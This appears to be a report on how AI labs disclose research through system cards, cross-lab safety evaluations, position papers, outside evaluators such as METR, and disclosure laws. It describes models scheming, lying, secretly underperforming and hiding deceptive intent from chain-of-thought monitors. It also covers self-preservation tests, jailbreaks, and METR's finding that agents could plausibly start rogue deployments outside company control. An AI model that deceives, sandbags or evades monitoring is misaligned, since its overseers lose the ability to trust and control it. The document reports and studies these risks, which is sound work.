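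Other corrections affect the record of who worked with whom. Anthropic added a note about the Center for AI Safety's contribution to a biology test two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone studying collaboration from the first day's version would have missed it.

OpenAI revised the alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after release. It added a warning that finding no failures in a test does not prove the model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. The change log lists the revisions but doesn't include the old chart or the HealthBench scores that OpenAI later corrected, so readers need a copy of the first version to see how much the scores changed.

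Google also warns in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update such documents "from time-to-time". According to a footnote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the model the card used to call "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and "Preview" refers to a later version. Someone who cited the card in April and followed the same link in June could easily have read about the wrong model.

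Those edits at least came with a note. Silent edits are visible only to people who saved an earlier copy, so nobody knows how common they are. Labs could solve this with almost no effort by keeping old versions online, each with a number and a date, as arXiv does.

Web documents can also be hard for programs to index correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is spread over many web pages, with a PDF as an alternative. The metadata of the page on "Blocker Deception" gives its official address as "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, so a program that relied on that address would look for the page on its own machine.

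### Knowledge of results and knowledge of methods

The table compares how well each type of document replaces a research paper, judging by the examples above.

| Knowledge | System card for a closed model | DeepSeek's R1 report | Research post |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model performs and fails | Better than most papers | Good on performance, poor on risk | Good on one narrow question |
| How the developer tested it | Usually clear, but often without the test materials | Good for public benchmarks | Varies, best when code is available |
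| How to train a similar model | Almost nothing | Substantial, but without data or code | Little about whole models |
| Why the company judged it safe | Partial | Very little | Usually outside the post's subject |

System cards give a broad and fairly frank account of how a commercial model behaves, a kind of publication that hardly existed in 2017. A rival can learn from them which abilities are possible, which tests are worth running and which failures to expect. They do not replace "Attention Is All You Need" or even the GPT-3 paper, because a rival still has to learn elsewhere how to build the model.

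The missing methods matter for safety as well as competition. Astra did far better than Sol on the honeypot test, and OpenAI credits its alignment improvements to changes throughout training, from the data mix to how it grades the model's work. The card's section on teaching the model good values is one paragraph long. It mentions a large and varied set of examples but omits how many OpenAI used, how it made them and which changes helped most. Another lab could learn from the card that it is possible to stop models from attacking the test equipment, but very little about how.

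## Joint work between labs and the documents it leaves

Competing labs have tested each other's models, co-authored papers and set up a private channel to warn each other about dangers. The number of co-authored papers is a poor measure of how much they exchange in these ways. Some of their closest technical work produced no joint paper, and one paper with 23 authors from four rival labs mostly recorded that they agreed.

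### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both companies loosened some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

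OpenAI's results for Claude were mixed. When OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made more false statements. In one of these tests, though, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they answered.

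OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying or secretly underperforming, with 13 simulated tasks it had designed with the evaluation company Apollo Research. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a situation where using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates across tasks. A model that schemes in 65 of 100 runs on one task and never on the other 12 averages 5%, the same as a model that schemes in five of 100 runs on every task. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks on which each model schemed rarely or never.

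Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 schemed least overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. But OpenAI had built nearly all the tasks to catch scheming in its own smaller reasoning models, which may have made its models look worse than they would on neutral tasks.

Anthropic's tests showed OpenAI how its models behaved in situations that its own tests didn't cover, including some that Anthropic labelled "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior". Anthropic learned that OpenAI's staff found Opus 4's written reasoning hard to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated this plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception. OpenAI tested Claude only through the public API, so it learned about Claude's behaviour but very little about how Anthropic trains it.

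This exercise would add nothing to a count of papers co-authored across labs. OpenAI's report lists "OpenAI" as its author and thanks the researchers at Anthropic without naming them. Anthropic published its half on its Alignment Science Blog, where it describes the work as "simultaneous alignment assessments". An analyst who added web posts by hand would find one report from each company but still no cross-lab paper. The same tests and results would have counted as one if the companies had published them in a single document with a named author from each side.

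Links between the reports are better evidence of the joint work. OpenAI's report links to Anthropic's and recommends reading both. Most citation databases don't treat web links as citations, but a program that did could connect the two reports.

### Forty-one authors on monitoring written reasoning

Six weeks earlier, researchers from several labs had signed a position paper, which argues for a view rather than mainly reporting new results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is about the reasoning that many models produce in ordinary language before they answer, known as a chain of thought. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper calls this opportunity "fragile" because new training methods or model designs could make the reasoning unreadable or eliminate it.

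The table shows the employers its authors listed, next to those on a 2026 paper about automating AI research.

| Listed employer | Monitoring paper, 2025 | Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2, one shared with a university |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| Other AI and technology companies | 3 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 41 | 22 |

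Under whole counting, the monitoring paper is one cross-lab paper. Some analysts instead count pairs of co-authors to measure how closely organisations are connected. This method gives the paper 173 links between people at competing frontier labs. Nineteen ordinary papers, each by three people from one lab and three from another, would create about as many. Fractional counting gives the four labs a combined 0.56 of a paper.

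The first two authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research, so people outside the labs probably did much of the drafting and coordination. Signing a position paper can also take far less work than joining an experiment. The author list doesn't show which of the 23 lab employees helped develop the argument and which read a draft and agreed with it.

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues contributed little or no new technical result. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), published three months later, cites it for the idea that monitoring models' written reasoning is a fragile opportunity. For evidence that hard tasks force models to write their reasoning down, the follow-up cites a separate study led by Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind, one of the position paper's 41 authors. It also says that measuring monitorability efficiently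 "remains an open problem", so the position paper had not supplied a method. The follow-up proposes one in which a language model grades whether a reader could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer (coverage). It includes the grading prompt for others to use.

Researchers were still building on the position paper a year later. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) quotes its phrase "fragile opportunity" and reports that training models for monitorability improved it. It distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits relevant information, people and other models can't understand the reasoning, or the monitor understands it but still makes the wrong prediction. It also warns that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on how long monitoring will work.

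The position paper usefully gave the labs a shared concern and a name for it, and it creates 173 links in a co-authorship database. The cross-evaluation creates none, even though OpenAI's comparison of o3 and Opus 4 provided new evidence on the question the position paper addressed, whether written reasoning reveals a model's intentions.

### The intelligence explosion paper

The next prominent paper of this kind, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, appeared on 28 September 2026. It is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The paper argues that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. It calls on governments to require reports from the companies, prepare ways to slow the process and plan for its effects.

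Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. None is from Google DeepMind, and none lists Meta as an affiliation. But *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Dawn Song, who listed the University of California, Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research. A program that reads affiliations would therefore miss the connection to Meta. Stan also reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's name on the paper does not commit OpenAI to its recommendations.

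The number of links between labs depends on three coding decisions:

- Anton Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic, and an analyst may credit only one.
- Eric Horvitz works at Microsoft, which some studies count as a frontier lab and others do not.
- Song could count for Berkeley or for Meta.

The paper has one pair of co-authors from competing labs, Pachocki and Clark, under the narrowest counting choices and nine pairs under the broadest. A program could also miss authors before counting any pairs if it took their names from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary page from GovAI, the research institute where the lead author works. That page lists only 12 of the 22 authors, followed by "et al."

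The paper contains somewhat more analysis than a typical statement of concern, though most of its evidence comes from earlier work. Its main calculation treats the quality of AI software, $A$, as growing at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ is how much extra labour helps and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so Chan and colleagues assume that $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The percentage growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if their ratio, $r=\lambda/\beta$, is above 1.

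Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$ from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the initial doubling time is 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. The uncertainty is large. In two of the three research fields that Ho and Whitfill studied, the 90% interval for $r$ extends well below 1, and progress would slow down if $r$ were below 1.

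Declining publication could bias this calculation. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If labs kept hiring researchers but let fewer of them publish, the count would understate the growth in labour. Progress would then appear to have required less additional labour than it did, and the estimate of $r$ would be too high.

The lab employees who co-wrote the paper do not seem to have contributed unpublished company data. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI did 26% of the company's research work with only light human oversight in August 2026, up from 1% in March, but Anthropic had already published those figures. They also list what researchers would need to estimate $r$ properly, including how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably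 have those numbers. Chan and colleagues reasonably ask governments to consider making companies report them, but a joint technical paper by the same people could in principle have included some of them.

Some authors still criticised their co-authors' employers. Four days after the paper came out, Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quoted Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI as warning that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases. A co-authorship database would record only that Chan and Manning had worked with people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

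### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023 and that other companies later joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, reports that every member company had agreed to share information about risks from frontier AI. The voluntary agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data), threats, and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

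The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on most models and tells Google, which fixes Gemini the same week. Google has learned something valuable from a rival, but the exchange leaves no public document, list of authors or citation. Because these exchanges are confidential, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of how useful they are.

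The companies probably share little capability research through this channel. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. A company can warn the others that models are becoming able to help with cyberattacks without explaining how it trained its own models.

Some of what the members share reaches the public indirectly. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful cyber and biological work. It also publishes issue briefs, including two from early 2025, one on thresholds in safety frameworks and one on reporting biological safety tests. The Forum is the named author of both, so readers can't tell whether a recommendation came from one company's experience or from that of all the members. A database that included these briefs would credit them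 to the Forum and record no link between any two labs.

Contacts that are even less formal leave fewer traces. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might informally tell a government agency about a new capability or early results from its own testing, and calls for clearer legal protections for such sharing. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three companies, with Google represented by Google DeepMind, had been working together on safety for several weeks before OpenAI disclosed it in September. The public learned of the work because OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, mentioned it to Bloomberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay asking the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Critics suspected that the companies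 had other motives for wanting antitrust relief.

Lab employees have also issued joint statements. The think tank IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Clark reprinted what appears to be the same statement on his website and noted that signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such a letter is good evidence of what many employees believe, but it contains no research, and a database that treated it as a paper would record more than 840,000 pairs of co-authors.

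### arXiv's rule on position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science category now considers position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). This restriction affects how many position papers appear in the databases. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion. Authors now have to provide proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

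The rule was a response to a flood of submissions to arXiv and was unrelated to the labs. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that language models had made papers without new research results "fast and easy to write". arXiv also described the change more as stricter enforcement of existing rules than as a new policy.

The monitoring paper came out in July 2025, before the rule. A similar paper today would have to wait for a conference or journal, or go on a website where publication databases might miss it. The wait could matter for a paper about a risk that may soon get worse, because labs might change how they train models before it appears. Some position papers can still go on arXiv, as the intelligence explosion paper did almost a year after the announcement. That need not have been an exception, because the rule applies only to the computer science category and allows peer-reviewed papers.

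The rule creates a break in the data on cross-lab papers. Suppose researchers from rival labs write six joint position papers and two joint technical papers every year. If the rule keeps three of the position papers off arXiv, the number of joint papers there falls from eight to five, and the technical share rises from 25% to 40%. The labs would appear to be working together less often but more seriously, even though their work had not changed. An analyst can avoid this error by counting position papers separately and also searching for them on the websites of labs and research institutes.

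### Whether position papers have replaced joint technical papers

Position papers are easier for a lab to approve. The monitoring and intelligence explosion papers revealed no training methods, and researchers could sign the second in a personal capacity. Every lab involved has to approve a joint paper, so one on a cheaper way to train reasoning models would be much harder to get past four sets of reviewers.

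Position papers have replaced joint technical papers only if the technical papers became rarer as position papers became more common, and two well-known position papers are not enough evidence of either trend. The two kinds of paper also compete for researchers' time less than the word "replaced" suggests, because a researcher may be able to read and sign a position paper in a few days without giving up a six-month experiment.

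Labs have also produced at least one recent joint technical paper. According to Anthropic, participants in its Fellows programme led the study in collaboration with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles, then tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on them. The models responded very differently to many of the scenarios, even models from the same company. The researchers used the results to find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its models to behave.

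This study contains a method that others could adapt and results that they could check, so it counts against any claim that labs now produce only joint statements. Whether it is a cross-lab paper depends on which companies count as major labs and who counts as their staff. Thinking Machines is much younger than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though Clark lists it among the major Western labs. An analyst also might not treat fellowship participants as Anthropic staff.

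The study with Thinking Machines and the 2025 cross-evaluation both tested how finished models behave, and neither required a company to explain how it had trained its models. Whether labs publish joint work may therefore depend more on its subject than on whether it is a position paper or a technical one. If so, labs will continue to publish joint work on testing models, at least occasionally, while joint papers on building them will stay rare.

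An analyst could test whether position papers have replaced joint technical work by reading every cross-lab paper from a few years before and after 2023. For each paper, the analyst would record whether it reports a new experiment and whether it explains how to improve a model or only how to examine one. If joint experiments on examining models held steady while position papers multiplied, the position papers would be an addition to joint technical work. If joint experiments of both kinds fell, the case for replacement would be stronger, although some of the missing work might have been published as separate reports, as happened in August 2025.

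## What outside evaluators, laws and other traces reveal

Labs show some outsiders material that they don't publish. An evaluator who works inside a company can read internal reports, interview staff and see test results for models the public can't use, but the company usually has some say over which details are published. Outsiders learn more through laws, stock market rules and indirect evidence, mostly about risks and results and very little about methods.

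### How an evaluator gets access

Anyone can test a released model, but evaluators need the company's agreement to see much else. METR, the non-profit that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI, lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which are known for their open weights.

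Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to models and free tokens, the units of text they charge for. It also has to keep their secrets, and in February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the unreleased model by a codename.

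Outside reviews often start from a private document. For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed both the report's argument and the cuts Anthropic had made for the public version. This gave readers of the public version at least an outsider's opinion of the passages they could not see.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

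Some evaluators are paid. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside the company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

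This is a good argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against using it as a source of information, because METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic probably disliked. Still, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording, and outsiders would not see what it left out. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two labs.

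### One report on four companies

METR's broadest study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without being under its control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents.

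METR concluded that agents in use at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, according to *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), URIBurner's summary of the findings. METR assessed what agents could do and whether the companies would stop them, and it did not report that a rogue deployment had happened.

METR wrote a private report for each company, then asked the companies which non-public evidence it could use in the public one. The companies could refuse to release a fact but had no editorial control over the conclusions. METR also stated that no company had cut anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

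The exercise put information from four rival labs into one public document, as a joint paper normally would. A co-authorship count would not include it, because METR is the author. The exercise was a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March, so its findings about the companies' models and controls were out of date by the autumn.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which cover the dangers from its models as a group and can include models it uses only internally. METR has reviewed several and has often thought better of their conclusions than of the reports themselves.

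Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also pointed out, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see. Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than including it and redacting parts, so there was no deleted passage for METR to comment on.

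In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR accepted, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

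METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and couldn't have known this without access.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar problem with how the report treated research speed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told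 readers more than "less than two".

Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed a figure like 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

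### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's most detailed look inside a lab appeared the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

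METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on a score that combines many benchmarks. It estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

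The figure fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were understated, some of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic would not be real.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the company now makes two years of its former progress every year, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of that extra year. METR considered this share very uncertain and thought that other factors had probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

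METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without much of the evidence for its findings. It explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

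This motive is credible, because evidence of what made research faster at Anthropic would help anyone else trying to speed up their own, but it is hard to check. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. However, some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside scientists cannot examine that evidence to reach their own.

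The conclusion spread much further than the caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens its summary with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human help, less than a year away. Readers were updating their forecasts based on METR's judgement because they could not examine most of the best evidence behind it.

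Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and spot a poor or overly friendly investigation (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra admits that perfect transparency is not possible. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included a methodology appendix but not the prompts or code METR used.

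Cotra also claims that labs learn from each other mainly through public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. By Cotra's account, researchers at AI companies read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but usually find too little detail to be much help. If Cotra is right, the Frontier Model Forum's private exchanges have not replaced published research, even for safety. However, the claim rests on conversations with lab researchers, who may be reluctant to tell an evaluator about private contacts.

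### The dispute over publication rights

Three weeks before METR published its assessment, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Yet in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

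The two people said the labs feared that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it much harder for embedded teams to produce another four-company report.

Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that it did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and what they published. It said newer evaluators needed its approval for their reports while they were getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details,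 and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

The timing may explain some of the disagreement. The sources said both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract stating that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That goes further than either company's reply or the terms METR accepted at Anthropic.

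A right to approve a report gives a company more power than a right to remove secrets, because the company can use approval to delay the report or argue over its conclusions. But the difference shrinks if the secrets are also the evidence. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. In its November assessment, for example, METR kept control of its conclusions but still lost most of its best evidence.

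### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October, in the same week as those talks, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 position paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, which they wrote before joining the company.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR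 was part of the job.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have a legitimate rule about how staff share secrets with an evaluator, and a researcher can break that rule while trying to help the evaluator. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

That effect could hinder evaluators even if OpenAI was right about the rules. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on interviews, and similar interviews at OpenAI would be less useful if staff were unsure what they could say. They would probably leave out the most important detail, and the evaluator might never learn of it.

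### A test that Britain did not get to run

A company can also turn an evaluator away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, apparently the government's AI Security Institute. Semafor gave no reason for the refusal, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the group that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, a description that fits METR, so the company was not refusing all outside scrutiny.

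The lab was choosing its examiner, which it could do because the British testing was voluntary. US government reviews do not necessarily help the public either. Semafor reported that organisations from the left and right had asked the Trump administration in writing to publish its AI security framework, and that it had declined. Without the framework, outsiders don't know what the government tests for or what it finds.

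### What the law makes public

Laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

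| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Permitted cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises catastrophic risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything other laws protect |
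| RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Broadly the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of training content, and summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model report, and technical details such as model size and training compute on request | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

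SB 53's full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A company that redacts a document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. METR's redaction statements provide similar explanations by agreement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

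The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who warned an evaluator would have less certain protection than an employee who wrote to the attorney general.

None of these laws requires a lab to publish a training method. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a company can comply with a document much like the system cards it already issues. The EU goes a little further by requiring developers to summarize their training content, and the Commission's template for that summary includes a list of the largest web domains they collected text from. A rival could learn something from the list, but not how the company filtered or mixed the data, which seems to matter more.

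Regulators in Brussels may therefore still receive the parameter counts that labs stopped publishing. This helps them decide which models need attention, but it doesn't help competitors or researchers who want to chart model sizes.

### Anthropic's filing for investors

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, US law required it to file a document describing its business and the main risks to investors. Companies can be sued for false or misleading statements in such a filing, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

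In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's threshold applies on either basis, so the disclosure doesn't confirm METR's judgement about the July models, nor does its timing prove that METR's review prompted it.

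Securities filings can also help to interpret publication counts, because they include audited accounts and US accounting rules require companies to disclose their research and development spending. If a lab's research budget triples while its number of papers stays the same, it may be publishing a smaller share of its findings. But it may just be paying for more computing power, so the difference is only a reason to look further.

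Investors need to know about a secret method only to the extent that it affects the value of their shares. A company can tell them that it depends on trade secrets without disclosing any, and it can usually redact confidential terms from the contracts it files if those terms are not material. Google and Meta also file accounts, but these cover much larger businesses that each include an AI lab.

### Indirect traces

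Researchers can also look for clues that a company unintentionally leaves about its research. These mainly help them decide where to investigate.

| Trace | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Subjects a lab is hiring for, and roughly when | Whether the work succeeded, or whether anyone took the job |
| Patents | A method, its inventors and a filing date | Methods the lab kept secret, or whether it uses the patented one |
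| Tests of released models | Abilities, failures and changes between versions | How the lab trained the model, or how good its unreleased models are |
| Figures on internal work | Changes in the pace of some activities | The quality of the work, or what it produced |

A lab that advertises thirty jobs for cryptographers is probably planning work on cryptography, but the adverts reveal nothing about results. A lack of adverts is even less informative, since a lab can recruit people privately or move its own staff, as Google DeepMind did with the AlphaFold team.

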